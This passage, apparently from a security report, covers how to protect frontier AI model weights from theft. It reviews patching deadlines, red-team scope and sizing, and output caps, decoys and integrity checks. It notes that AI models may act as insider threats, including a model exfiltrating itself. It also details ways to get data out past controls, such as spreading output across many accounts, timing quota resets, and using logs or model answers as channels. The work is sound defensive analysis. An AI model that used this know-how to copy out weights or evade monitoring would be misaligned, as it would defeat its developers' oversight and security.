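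In its response to a newer CISA directive on repairs, FedRAMP (2026) called its own monthly scanning process insufficient and moved the mandatory date for the new rules forward from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Most of the new intervals are only recommendations. For a Class D provider on the Rev5 route, the only binding interval for checking machines is still a month. The recommended daily and weekly checks are much closer to what protecting weights requires, but a developer that adopts them should make them requirements in its own policy.

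### How long a repair may take

Lunato and Hughes, who write for the cloud company Knox Systems, say that FedRAMP's outgoing process gives providers 30, 90 or 180 days to repair a flaw, counted from the scan that finds it. With monthly scans, a flaw on the shortest deadline could stay open for about 60 days.

The newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04, requires agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. CISA (2026) gives the speed of attacks as a reason and adds that AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The directive sets each deadline by four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the machine from a public network? Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can an attacker automate every step? Would the attacker gain total control of the system? Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by a company that sells vulnerability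 scanners, explains the resulting deadlines:

- **Three days, with a check for compromise:** flaws in the catalogue that give total control, on any machine.
- **Three days:** some other high-risk flaws, such as one that attackers can automate to gain total control of an exposed machine.
- **14 days:** most other flaws in the catalogue and several high-risk combinations outside it.
- **60 days:** lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an internal machine.
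- **The next system upgrade:** flaws for which all four answers are no.

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, 1 per cent of the flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It objects that the directive does not address flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

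FedRAMP's rules address the first objection by accepting mitigation. In Class D, a provider should at least partly mitigate the most damaging likely-exploitable flaws within 12 hours if they are reachable from the internet, and within a day if they are not. Minor flaws that attackers are unlikely to exploit can wait 192 days. These recommended deadlines run from the provider's evaluation of the flaw, so any delay between the scan and the evaluation adds to the total time.

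Both schemes allow more time to fix many flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach. This suits an ordinary office network but suits model weights poorly, because the worst attackers include employees and intruders who are already inside. For example, CISA's scheme could let a flaw in an internal key-management server wait until the next upgrade if the flaw gives only partial control, attackers have not yet used it, and they can't automate the attack. Yet partial control might be enough to release a decryption key. A developer could correct for this by treating every machine on the path to the weights as publicly exposed, and any flaw that gives access to keys or weights as giving total control.

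The check for compromise, by contrast, applies well to model weights, because patching a vulnerability on the third day does not undo a theft on the first.

### RAND's deadlines and the speed of attacks

RAND's deadlines for software updates start when the supplier releases the update, so a slow scan does not extend them. RAND gives the figures for SL2 and SL3 as examples of "frequent" and "very frequent" updating. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many exploited flaws attackers would already be using by the production deadline.

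| Level | Personal devices | Production systems | Exploited before the production deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 2 weeks for corporate devices in general | 2 weeks, or a month if updating is difficult or risky | 30%, or 38% at a month |
| SL2, security updates | 7 days | 21 days | 33% |
| SL3, critical security updates | 2 days | 7 days | 26% |

The estimates use VulnCheck's breakdown for the first half of 2026, in which attackers exploited 23 per cent of flaws by the day of publication and another 15 per cent within 31 days. They assume that the update appears on publication day and that the later attacks are spread evenly over the month. With a seven-day deadline, the estimated share of flaws exploited by the deadline is therefore 23 + 15 × 7/31, or about 26 per cent. If attacks cluster in the first few days, the SL2 and SL3 figures are too low.

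On these figures, cutting the production deadline from a month to a week considerably reduces exposure. Cutting it further, to two days, would reduce the share only from 26 to 24 per cent, and no deadline can bring it below 23 per cent. SL3's deadlines, which RAND set in 2024, therefore still look reasonable against ordinary attackers. CISA's three-day deadline is stricter for the flaws that matter most, and a developer could adopt it for flaws under active attack without speeding up every other update. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 rely on isolation and extra layers of defence rather than shorter deadlines, which is sensible against states that know of unpublished flaws.

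At SL3, critical updates must be installed within seven days, while other updates keep the 21-day deadline from SL2. At both levels, RAND calls for machines that miss a deadline to lose access. It also applies the deadlines to firmware and microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. Meeting a deadline on a training cluster could mean interrupting a run to update a driver. A company that saves checkpoints often and updates the machines in groups will lose less work and have less reason to ask for exceptions.

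Most organisations repair flaws much more slowly than this. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Tenable gives 43 days as the median time for full repair, so half of the repairs took more than six times as long as SL3's production deadline allows. Attackers were known to use these flaws, which made the case for repairing them especially clear.

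### What scanners miss

A scanner's catalogue of known flaws omits many of the ways to reach weights, especially those through the company's own code. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the single weight at a given position, which an engineer could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. A tool that lets users run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors) can leak the weights in a similar way. Both programs work as intended and might contain no known flaw, so only someone who asks how an attacker would misuse them will see the problem.

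Excessive permissions also look normal to a scanner, for example when an engineer changes teams but keeps access to the weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for the security team to track which people, devices and services can reach what, and to remove unnecessary permissions "frequently", but it gives no interval. A script can easily compare actual permissions with an approved list every day, but someone still has to keep the list accurate. At SL3, RAND also calls for permissions to expire unless someone renews them, which removes forgotten access without anyone having to find it.

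Attackers can also combine faults that look minor on their own. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the supplier had patched more than two years earlier. The attackers went on to take the company's vault. A scan of office machines would have missed the home computer, and a ranking that scored each flaw separately might have put a media player near the bottom. Any scheme that defers 60 per cent of flaws has the same weakness, because some of those flaws may be steps in a longer attack.

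Deliberately malicious code is harder still to catch. RAND lists two examples. In December 2022, a package used by PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, was compromised, and in 2024 a back door was found in a common Linux utility. A scanner has nothing to match such code against until someone discovers it. SL3's frequent comparison of running software with a protected reference copy will reveal later changes, but it will miss a back door already in the reference copy.

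FedRAMP's new rules address some of these limits by defining detection to include more than scanning. Providers must use appropriate techniques, and the rules list penetration tests, supply chain monitoring and rewards for outsiders who report flaws among them. Providers must also treat a failure of the detection process, such as a scanner that silently stops logging in to 40 servers, as a vulnerability.

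### AI tools and the repair queue

AI models could extend automated checks to the company's own code, since they can look for faulty logic that no catalogue describes. Lunato and Hughes attribute part of FedRAMP's urgency to AI-driven discovery of flaws, and Tenable claims that AI speeds up attackers at every stage, but neither source gives a measured rate of correct findings or successful repairs. Garrity's list of published flaws found with AI help is better evidence that the tools find real problems, but it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate because researchers publish only the flaws they confirm.

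The false-alarm rate matters because serious flaws are rare. Suppose a tool reviews 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. It catches 80 per cent of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. The team receives 16 real findings and about 100 false alarms, so 86 per cent of the reports are wrong. At two hours per report, checking them all would take one person nearly six working weeks.

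If the tool must prove each flaw with a working attack on a test copy, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent, but the share of flaws it catches also falls, to 60 per cent. The team then receives 12 real findings and about 10 false alarms. It saves most of the checking time but misses four more flaws. These rates are invented, but a company can measure its own by planting known flaws in a copy of its code before it relies on a tool.

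Finding more flaws also lengthens the repair queue. A team that can fix 10 flaws a week keeps up with 9 new ones. If an AI tool raises the number of new flaws to 12, the backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 after a year. A new finding would then wait more than 10 weeks for its turn. Strictly ranking flaws by danger gets the worst ones fixed sooner, but only more repair capacity stops the queue from growing.

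AI tools that write patches could help a company fix more flaws if writing the patch is the slow step. A proposed patch still has to stop the original attack, pass the company's tests and reach every affected machine. For code that guards weights, some of the delay is intentional. RAND recommends that two people approve each change to sensitive code at SL3. At SL4, it recommends waiting at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the weight interface, so that an intruder cannot get a change approved overnight. That wait is longer than FedRAMP's 12-hour limit for the worst flaws in Class D. A developer that follows both would have to shut off or restrict the affected interface first, then repair it after the review.

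## Penetration tests and red-team exercises

A scanner won't detect a permitted function that returns weights one at a time, or a chain of small faults that leads to a storage server. Finding these requires people who try to break in. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, calls penetration testing "highly manual". For instance, a tester who gets into one server uses it as a base for the next attack. How much testers can find in a penetration test or red-team exercise therefore depends on who they are and what the company lets them try.

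### From scope to retest

In an ordinary commercial test, the client gives the testers a list of addresses or applications to try to break into. If the goal is to reach the weights, the company has to start by listing every place where someone could read the weights, decrypt them or run code beside them. It then adds everything that connects to those places, including staff laptops, the login service, the code repository and suppliers' remote connections. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, describes a similarly wide scope for FedRAMP red-team exercises, which cover corporate systems as well as the certified service.

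The scope of a test depends on an accurate inventory of where the weights are stored. PCI DSS requires organisations to confirm the scope of their card systems every 12 months (every six for service providers) and after significant changes. They must identify every location that holds card data, including backups, and the guidance suggests using search tools to find stray data in places such as error logs. A developer can do the same for checkpoints before each test. The weights of frontier models take up terabytes, as RAND notes, so a search for very large files should find most full copies, although it could miss a copy split into pieces.

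Many developers rent their computing power, so testers may also need a cloud company's permission. PCI DSS requires companies that host several customers on shared systems to either give customers prompt access to run their own external penetration tests or show them evidence of equivalent ones. That rule protects only payment card data, so a developer who wants the same right for model weights has to put it in the contract.

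The rules of engagement then record who authorised the test, when it runs, what the testers may not do and whom they call if something breaks. Two rules matter more for weights than for most targets. First, testers should not copy real weights, because a successful test would create another copy to protect. The company can instead store a dummy file behind the same permissions and encryption, and count reading it as success. If the dummy has weaker protection, reading it does not show that the testers could have read the real weights. Second, the rules should say which machines the testers may not disturb, since a crash on a training cluster could waste days of work. Separate tests check whether a file that the testers have reached could leave the protected environment.

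Testers keep a timestamped log of their actions. If they find a serious weakness that an attacker could exploit immediately, they should report it at once. The final report is usually a ranked list of weaknesses. According to PCI DSS guidance, a penetration test has no pass or fail, and one that finds nothing typically reflects the tester's shortcomings more than the client's good security. This is a little unfair to clients with strong defenses, but it is a useful warning to companies that want to advertise a clean result.

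PCI DSS requires organisations to correct exploitable weaknesses according to their risk and then repeat the penetration test to verify the corrections. A retest that only repeats the original steps shows only that those steps no longer work. If the team reached the weights through a debugging tool with too much access, the testers should also try the other tools that share its account. Retests are easier to arrange if the original contract includes the days needed for them.

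### The choices that decide what a test is worth

A test examines only the defences the team reaches from its starting point, so a team that starts outside and never gets in learns nothing about the inner layers.

| Starting point | What the testers receive | What the test examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public information only | The outer defences, and whatever lies behind any that fail | The inner layers, if the outer ones hold |
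| Employee | An ordinary account and laptop | Internal permissions and the separation between networks | The outer defences and staff with special access to weights |
| Contractor | A supplier's account or remote connection | The limits on outside staff | The accounts of the company's own staff |
| AI agent | The tools, credentials and sandbox of an agent that the company runs | Whether those limits hold against hostile actions from inside | Routes that need a human, such as entering a building |

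The test in the last row is newer than the others. The Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code for short) of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) counts AI models among insider threats and gives a model exfiltrating itself as an example. Human testers can take over an agent's account and see what its permissions let them reach. They can also instruct a capable model to try, which shows what it can do at machine speed. One line of configuration can change an agent's permissions, so this test needs to be repeated whenever agents are allowed to do more.

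Giving testers design documents and source code saves them weeks of exploration. A patient attacker could get the same material from a former employee or a stolen repository, so withholding it mostly keeps the company from learning about its weaknesses. However, a team that is given the material can't measure how hard it is to obtain.

To test detection, a red-team exercise has to stay secret from most of the defenders. According to Schellman, often only a few high-priority contacts know of it. If the defenders raise an alarm, someone has to tell them whether to stop responding, and a contact who assumes that every alarm comes from the red team could let a real thief continue. The red team's timed log can help the contact check whether the red team caused the alarm, provided that someone can consult it at night. Some exercises start in secret and end with testers and defenders replaying the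 attack together, so the defenders can learn why they missed it.

The length of a test affects how well it measures detection, as well as how many weaknesses it finds. A team with only two weeks has to hurry, which makes it easier to detect. The defenders may catch the team and conclude that they would also catch an attacker who makes one careful move a week. A short test will also miss rare opportunities, such as the day engineers switch off some controls to move a model to a new cluster.

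### How large a test must be to support a claim

Companies that sign the EU Code must name the attackers that their security should stop, and the list must include "non-state external threats". The Code describes these as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who work for several months on one operation with a budget of up to €1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This is close to RAND's OC3 category without the insider. Although the definition describes an attacker, it can also help to judge whether a test was large enough.

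The Code does not define "several". If it means three months of 21 working days each, ten people would work 630 person-days. A budget of €1 million would then allow nearly €1,600 per person-day, a plausible price for skilled work. A short commercial test might employ two people for two weeks, or 20 person-days, so the attacker would have more than 30 times as much working time as the testers.

The EU's rules for financial-sector tests fall in between. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), selected financial companies undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates attackers that intelligence specialists consider likely. The technical standards for these tests require at least 12 weeks of active testing and, for an external team, a manager and at least two other testers. Three people working full time for 12 weeks comes to 180 person-days.

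Suppose that a route to the weights, if one exists, takes an average of 200 person-days to find, with the same chance of success each day. A test of *n* person-days then finds an existing route with probability 1 − e^(−n/200). Suppose also that, before the test, the company thought there was a 50% chance that such a route existed.

| Test | Person-days | Chance of finding the route, if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean result |
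|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for two weeks | 20 | 10% | 48% |
| Three people for 12 weeks | 180 | 59% | 29% |
| Ten people for three months | 630 | 96% | 4% |

The 200 days and the even odds are invented, but the comparison holds for any route that takes months of work to find. A clean short test should barely change what the company believes about an attacker of this size. But if two people reach the weights in two weeks, the claim of protection against ten people with three months is false, and a larger test would waste money until the company has repaired the route.

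A smaller team can partly compensate with inside knowledge. If documents and credentials double what three testers achieve in a day, their 180 days count as 360, and the chance that a route remains after a clean result falls from 29 to 14 per cent. To match the ten attackers, the three testers would need inside knowledge to make each day 3.5 times as productive, which seems possible if they can skip the whole search for a way in. The two-person team would need each day to be more than 30 times as productive, which does not seem possible. Several tests of different layers can also add up to a larger one if the system has not changed much in between.

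At an assumed €1,500 per person-day, the three tests would cost €30,000, €270,000 and €945,000. The largest test would cost little more than 1 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. For a company that trains such models, finding enough testers it trusts is probably harder than paying them.

Even the largest test would cover only outsiders. The EU Code also requires security against insiders, as a separate threat, so a claim to meet both goals needs a second test that starts with an insider's access. That test is harder to size because the definition of insiders doesn't specify a number of people or a budget.

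### How often current texts call for tests

The usual interval for an ordinary penetration test is 12 months, and some texts also call for a test after an event such as a significant change to the system. Texts that use this interval include PCI DSS, FedRAMP's outgoing process and three other sets of government rules. Level 3 of the US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its highest level, applies to defence contractors that handle especially sensitive information. New York's cybersecurity regulation covers banks, insurers and other financial companies that the state supervises. DORA has applied to EU financial companies since January 2025, and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework guides how DORA's threat-led tests are conducted.

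Two texts are specific to AI. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, has a requirement for assessments of AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls, to companies that develop models.

| Text | Test | Longest interval | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
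| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Penetration tests from inside and outside | 12 months | Significant upgrade or change |
| Same | Tests of the barriers around card systems | 12 months; 6 for service providers | Any change to the barriers |
| FedRAMP Rev5, outgoing process | Penetration test | 12 months | Not compared here |
| CMMC Level 3 | Penetration test | 12 months | Significant security changes |
| New York's financial rules | Penetration tests from inside and outside | 12 months | None for these tests; material changes trigger scans |
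| DORA | Tests of systems behind critical functions | 12 months | None fixed |
| DORA, selected companies | Threat-led penetration test on live systems | 3 years, which supervisors can change | None fixed |
| HITRUST | Security assessment, such as AI red-teaming or a penetration test | 12 months | Before new models, and before new or significantly changed infrastructure |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Penetration test by independent third parties | None given | Major system changes |

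Each of these texts binds only certain companies, and none was written specifically to prevent weight theft. Applying any of their testing intervals to model weights is therefore an inference, even for the two AI texts.

The PCI rule on testing network barriers may be the closest match to weight protection. Service providers that isolate card systems from other networks must test that isolation every six months, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* confirms. The standard explains that service providers' networks are larger, more complex and change more often, so their barriers are more likely to fail. PCI guidance recommends testing the barriers as often as possible. AI companies' clusters also change often, so a developer that relies on an isolated network to protect its weights should test the barrier at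 least twice a year, even if it tests everything else yearly.

HITRUST has the best triggers because it requires the assessment before a change goes live. But "prior to deployment" is late for weights, since a thief can copy a model as soon as training has made it valuable, which may be months before its public release. The requirement also accepts AI red-teaming, which often means trying to make a model misbehave, and its examples of AI-specific threats are poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (recovering training data from a model's answers). A company could therefore satisfy an assessor with a report on its chatbot's behavior and never test the servers that store the weights.

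The AI Controls Matrix is stricter about who performs penetration tests but looser about how often. It calls for independent third parties to run them periodically, at intervals the company defines. It also requires an independent audit at least once a year, but that audit could simply confirm that the company tests every three years, as its policy says. The accompanying guidance, which is the same for model developers as for everyone else, has seven items. The first six cover assessing the impact of vulnerabilities, and only the last concerns the test itself.

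FedRAMP is moving away from a common testing interval. Its older process requires an independent assessment at least once a year, according to FedRAMP's legacy page *Annual Assessments*. Synack, a company that sells penetration tests, says that the single named annual test is giving way to continuous evaluation of vulnerabilities, with a yearly validation. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP would remove most of the values it had filled in for the blanks in NIST's controls. Providers will set their own values, starting with their first assessment completed after 1 January 2027. The notice doesn't mention penetration tests, but NIST's control for them leaves the frequency blank, so cloud providers will probably choose that too.

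FedRAMP's reason matters to anyone setting a minimum for weights. FedRAMP argues that a minimum also becomes a maximum, because almost no provider tries to exceed the required value. If a rule requires action every 30 days, a company that could act daily will aim for 30. FedRAMP bases this on its own experience and gives no figures. It may well be right about companies that could easily do more, but a company that would prefer to do less now has no minimum to meet. Companies can run automated checks more often at little cost, so a rule that discourages them from doing so causes a real loss. Few companies would buy extra penetration tests merely because a rule had disappeared, so the minimum for those tests seems worth keeping.

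### Why yearly tests are common and threat-led tests are rare

None of these texts presents evidence that 12 months is the right interval. A year fits budgets, audits and contracts, and makes compliance easy for a regulator to check. Where a text adds triggers, they partly offset the weakness of a fixed interval. But a company that changes its systems every week still has to decide which changes are "significant", and it has an obvious reason to decide that few are.

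DORA requires nearly all the companies it covers to test important systems every year. It also requires a more realistic, threat-led test every three years, but only from companies that the authorities select. The threat-led test is less frequent because it needs specialists to study likely attackers, a red team for at least 12 weeks, and a small group inside the company to supervise it in secret. It also runs on live systems, where a mistake can interrupt real business. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, likewise reserves red-team exercises for the cloud services where a compromise would do the most harm.

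There is also a reasonable argument for waiting longer between exercises. An exercise may show that the monitoring team can't tell an intruder using a stolen account from a busy engineer, and fixing that can take a year of hiring and new tools. A second exercise after six months would mostly show the same problem.

But three years is a long time for attackers' tools to improve. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 200-fold between one threat-led test and the next. At AISI's older estimate of eight months, it would grow about 23-fold. Such a trend can't be relied on for three years, and task length does not translate directly into successful theft. Still, a red team's conclusion about what a small group of attackers can do will probably be out of date well before three years have passed.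 DORA and Elevate Consult would reserve the expensive test for high-impact targets, and model weights are that kind of target, so a developer has good reason to use DORA's method but test more often than every three years.

### What published exercises have found

The most detailed public accounts of these tests concern organisations other than AI developers, although AI developers' own results would be the best evidence. CISA has published several of its red-team assessments, three of which describe the whole attack.

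| Published | Target | How the team got in | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | A large critical infrastructure organisation with several sites | Deceptive emails to staff at two sites | Nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response |
| July 2024 | A US federal agency | A known flaw in an unpatched web server and, separately, a deceptive email | Nothing for about five months |
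| November 2024 | A critical infrastructure organisation | A remote-control program left behind by an earlier security test | Some of the early activity, but they did not act on it promptly |

None of the three entries relied on an unknown flaw. A scan followed by prompt repair would have blocked entry through the web server, though no vulnerability scan would have stopped a deceptive email. The agency took more than two weeks to install the server's patch even after the red team reported the problem to its contacts.

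In the 2023 case, CISA considered the organisation's security mature. The red team moved between sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive business systems. It then took 13 deliberately noticeable actions to test the defenders' response, but they never detected the team. A request for a second login factor stopped the team at one sensitive system, and it ran out of time at another. The first result modestly supports RAND's demand for independent layers, because the login requirement worked even though detection failed completely. The second shows that the length of a test can determine its result.

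The November 2024 case shows a risk of frequent testing. An earlier tester working for the organisation had left a way in, and the red team used it to take over the organisation's main Windows network and several sensitive systems. Each engagement should therefore end with the removal of every account and program the testers added, and the retest should check that they are gone.

The three cases show that an organisation can run for months without noticing an intruder. Five months is ample time to copy a set of weights, and a developer that has never run a secret exercise has little basis for saying that it would notice sooner. Three cases can't show how often red teams succeed, especially since organisations that ask CISA for help may differ from those that do not, and CISA chooses which results to publish. None of the targets was an AI company, and some AI companies surely watch their weights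 more closely than these organisations watched their networks.

### Who should do the testing

Standards differ on how independent a tester must be. PCI DSS allows qualified, organisationally independent employees to test, so a company's own red team can test systems as long as they are not its own. Older NIST wording, which STIG Viewer reproduces, calls for testers without real or apparent conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the target. According to Elevate Consult, FedRAMP's new rules bar an adviser who helped a provider prepare from being the independent tester of that work.

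The EU Code has the strictest definition of "independent external". It excludes anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through management, and requires that the company have no control over the tester's conclusions. Every paid tester depends on the client a little. A firm can probably report bad results to a developer that provides a tenth of its income, but it might hesitate if that developer provides half.

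An in-house team knows the systems, can test every week and does not spread knowledge of the defences to another company. But it shares the blind spots of the people who built the systems, and its members may hesitate to embarrass a colleague. FedRAMP's Rev5 process tried a compromise for red-team exercises. Schellman's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) explains that a provider could hire an outside assessor for the exercise or run it internally and have the assessor attest to it. DORA lets some companies use internal testers for threat-led tests but requires an external team for every third test. Large banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must always use external testers.

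Hiring the same outside firm every year has some of the drawbacks of an in-house team. Suppose a firm's methods can find 60 per cent of the serious weaknesses in a system but cannot find the rest. After three yearly tests by that firm, 40 per cent remain undiscovered. If three firms each test once, each finds 60 per cent, and the weaknesses they miss are unrelated, only about 6 per cent remain (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real firms share tools and training, so the true figure lies between 6 and 40 per cent.

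Rotation also has drawbacks. A new firm spends its first days learning what the old one knew, and each change adds people who know how to reach the weights. A company can limit both problems by alternating between two or three firms and starting each test from the previous findings. It should also change the individual testers more often than the firm, since blind spots belong largely to individuals.

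### Buildings and staff

Twelve of the 38 routes on RAND's list involve physical access or people, and a test confined to networks does not cover them. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes penetration tests of buildings, and the EU Code's red-teaming is meant to check physical access as well as networks. In a physical test, a tester might follow an employee through a door, pose as a technician, or try to connect a device in a room near the cluster. The company learns whether anyone challenged the tester and whether the doors and cameras produced a record.

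Permission for a physical test is more complicated than for a network test. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and did not know about the test. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A developer whose weights are stored in a rented data centre could put its testers in the same position, so the testers have to carry the landlord's written agreement.

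Tests of staff usually start with deceptive emails and calls. How many people report the approach, and how quickly, is often a more useful measure than how many are fooled, because one report can warn everyone else. The EU Code also calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing" against insider threats, but doesn't specify its content or frequency. In one version, a tester would offer an engineer money for access. Such a test needs legal advice first, and it could damage the trust that makes people report real approaches.

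Offering staff fake bribes would also prove less than it seems to. If 100 people can reach the weights and ten randomly chosen ones all refuse a bribe, as many as a quarter of the 100 might still accept one, at 95 per cent confidence, and a thief needs only one of them. Testers learn more by assuming that someone has accepted and running a network test with that insider's credentials to measure how far the person could get alone. That test can run every few months without deceiving any staff except those who watch the alarms.

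## Testing whether weights can leave the protected environment

A tester who reaches the weights has done only part of what a thief must do, because the thief also has to get the files out. Most secrets, such as a password or a design insight, can leak in a single message or conversation, but the weights of a frontier model can fill a terabyte (TB, or 1,000 gigabytes) or more. Limiting how fast data can leave a company therefore limits how fast anyone can steal the weights.

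*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, gives the basic reasoning for limiting how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 GB leaves, no thief can have taken more than 10 GB. The limit works as well against a bribed engineer or an unknown flaw as against an ordinary intruder, so testers don't have to guess the method of attack. They do have to check that the limit works, that no route avoids it and that no copy of the weights lies outside it.

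### How long a theft would take

One option in RAND's SL3 benchmark lets researchers run any code on the weights inside a secure environment that limits what comes out. RAND's example limits are 1 GB a month for each researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, since a compressed or partial copy may still perform well. For a 1 TB model, a thief would need at most 100 GB, which 50 accounts together could send in about two months, compared with 100 months for one account.

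If an attacker spread a theft across many accounts, no single account would exceed its quota. An exit test therefore has to send harmless data from many accounts at once and check whether anyone notices the total. RAND's SL3 monitoring adds up activity across each user's sessions and across all users, which should also expose one attacker using many false accounts.

Someone also has to review the combined output much more often than every two months. If the 50 accounts sent data at a steady pace, half of the useful weights would leave between two monthly reviews, and about 12 per cent between two weekly ones. But if quotas reset on the first of the month, the accounts could send 50 GB on the last day of one month and another 50 GB the next day. An hourly limit would prevent this, and an automatic alarm on the daily total could catch it after the first 50 GB.

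RAND's other example limits differ widely. The table applies them to the same 1 TB model.

| RAND's example | Output in a year | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server limited to 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 29 years |
| SL3: 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | 10 GB | 10 years |
| SL3: one researcher with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 8 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 2 months |
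| SL4: 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, over all connections | 50 GB | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network | 600 GB | 2 months |

The 50 quotas add up to 60 times the 1 per cent limit, although RAND offers both for the same kind of environment. A developer that hands out quotas also needs a cap on their total. The SL5 figure looks oddly loose and would match the 5 per cent limit only for a 12 TB model, but SL5 relies less on volume limits because several people must approve whatever leaves the isolated network, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. RAND acknowledges that setting the SL4 threshold accurately needs more research. Until then, a developer is better off calculating the theft time for its own model than copying any of these figures.

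### Trying to get data out

At SL4, RAND calls for software inside the protected environment that continually tries to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet. Some practitioners call this blue-dye testing. The company runs the outside machine, and any message that arrives there reveals a gap in the isolation. A lack of messages doesn't prove that the isolation works, because the test program may have crashed, so the company should also confirm that each attempt took place, for example by finding the blocked connection in the boundary's log.

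RAND gives no interval beyond "continually", but an automated attempt takes so few resources that it could run every hour. An accidental opening that the test can detect would then go unnoticed for half an hour on average. That may still be too long, because 100 GB can leave in about 13 minutes over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second. Hourly tests shorten the time an opening lasts, but only a working bandwidth cap can stop a thief who is already waiting for one. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, for instance cables with limited bandwidth.

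Testers can check the cap directly, although RAND does not describe such a test. For a 1 TB model, a cap of 5 per cent a year allows about 1.6 KB a second. If testers flood every outgoing connection with harmless data for an hour, no more than 5.7 MB should arrive in total. They have to test all the connections at the same time because the cap applies to their sum. They should repeat the test whenever someone replaces a cable, a network card or the device that limits the rate, since a faster part could raise the cap even if the software stays the same.

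RAND's SL4 benchmark adds manual attempts. A team starts on the server that stores the weights, assuming every earlier defence has failed, and looks for creative ways to get data out. Likely routes are channels with legitimate uses, such as logs, backups, error reports and the model's own answers. The dummy file that stands in for the weights should contain random data, because weights are harder to compress than text and a file of repeated text would pass a size limit more easily than real weights. The team then records how much data got out, how long it took and when the defenders noticed. RAND sets no interval for these tests, but a new outgoing connection is an obvious reason to repeat them.

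Some designs include a simple rule that testers can try to break. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request. Testers can send an unrequested message and see whether the boundary blocks it. The rule does not stop a thief who sends the requests from outside, so the paper combines it with traffic monitoring and identity checks on users. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Testers can try to send data the other way. RAND believes such centres can be built with proven technology, but their fixed software and limited connectivity would rule out many uses.

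### Decoys and reference copies

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake copy of the weights on a server that looks poorly protected and that no employee has permission to use. Opening the file sets off an alarm. RAND includes decoys at SL3 and asks for better ones at SL4, but notes that many experts think they are ineffective. It cites no measurements of whether they work.

Decoy weights work better against outside attackers than against insiders. An intruder who finds five real copies and five decoys, and can't tell them apart, has an even chance of opening a decoy first. An engineer who works with the real weights every day will never open one. A developer that counts decoys among its defences against insiders is therefore probably overestimating its protection.

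A decoy file may never have raised an alarm because no thief has opened it, or because the alarm is broken. The security team can check that the alarm works by opening the file from an unfamiliar account and timing the response. No published text seems to set an interval for this check, but it takes a few minutes, so doing it monthly would add little work.

To detect changes to its software, the company keeps a "gold image", RAND's term for a read-only, known-good copy of all the software that matters to the security of the weights. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does, and "frequently" compares every running copy with the gold image. The software that enforces output limits deserves the closest attention, because an intruder could loosen a limit weeks before exploiting the change. RAND wants the company to correct innocent mismatches too, since a careless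 change can weaken security as much as a deliberate one.

An intruder who controls a machine may be able to make it report the right fingerprint, so the check should rely on something outside that machine's control, such as a security chip. Comparing software fingerprints will not reveal a replaced cable or a hidden transmitter.

### Checks on access, devices and copies

Output limits protect only the copies of the weights behind them, and only from people and devices that cannot bypass them. Several recurring checks cover these gaps.

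| Check | Longest interval | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which people and software may access the weights | 6 months | The EU Code (Appendix 4.3), for companies that sign it |
| Sweep of the premises for unauthorised devices | 1 month | RAND's example for SL3 |
| Inspection of every device in the completely isolated network | 1 week | RAND's example for SL5 |
| Search for copies that break the storage rules, unless the system prevents them | "Regularly" | RAND, SL2 |
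| Comparison of the copy register with the copies that exist | None given | Inferred from RAND's rules on copying |

With six months between audits, an account that should have been closed just after one audit could stay open until the next. Fifty accounts could send out 100 GB in a third of that time. The audit works better as a check on faster controls, such as permissions that expire automatically, than as the main way to find old accounts.

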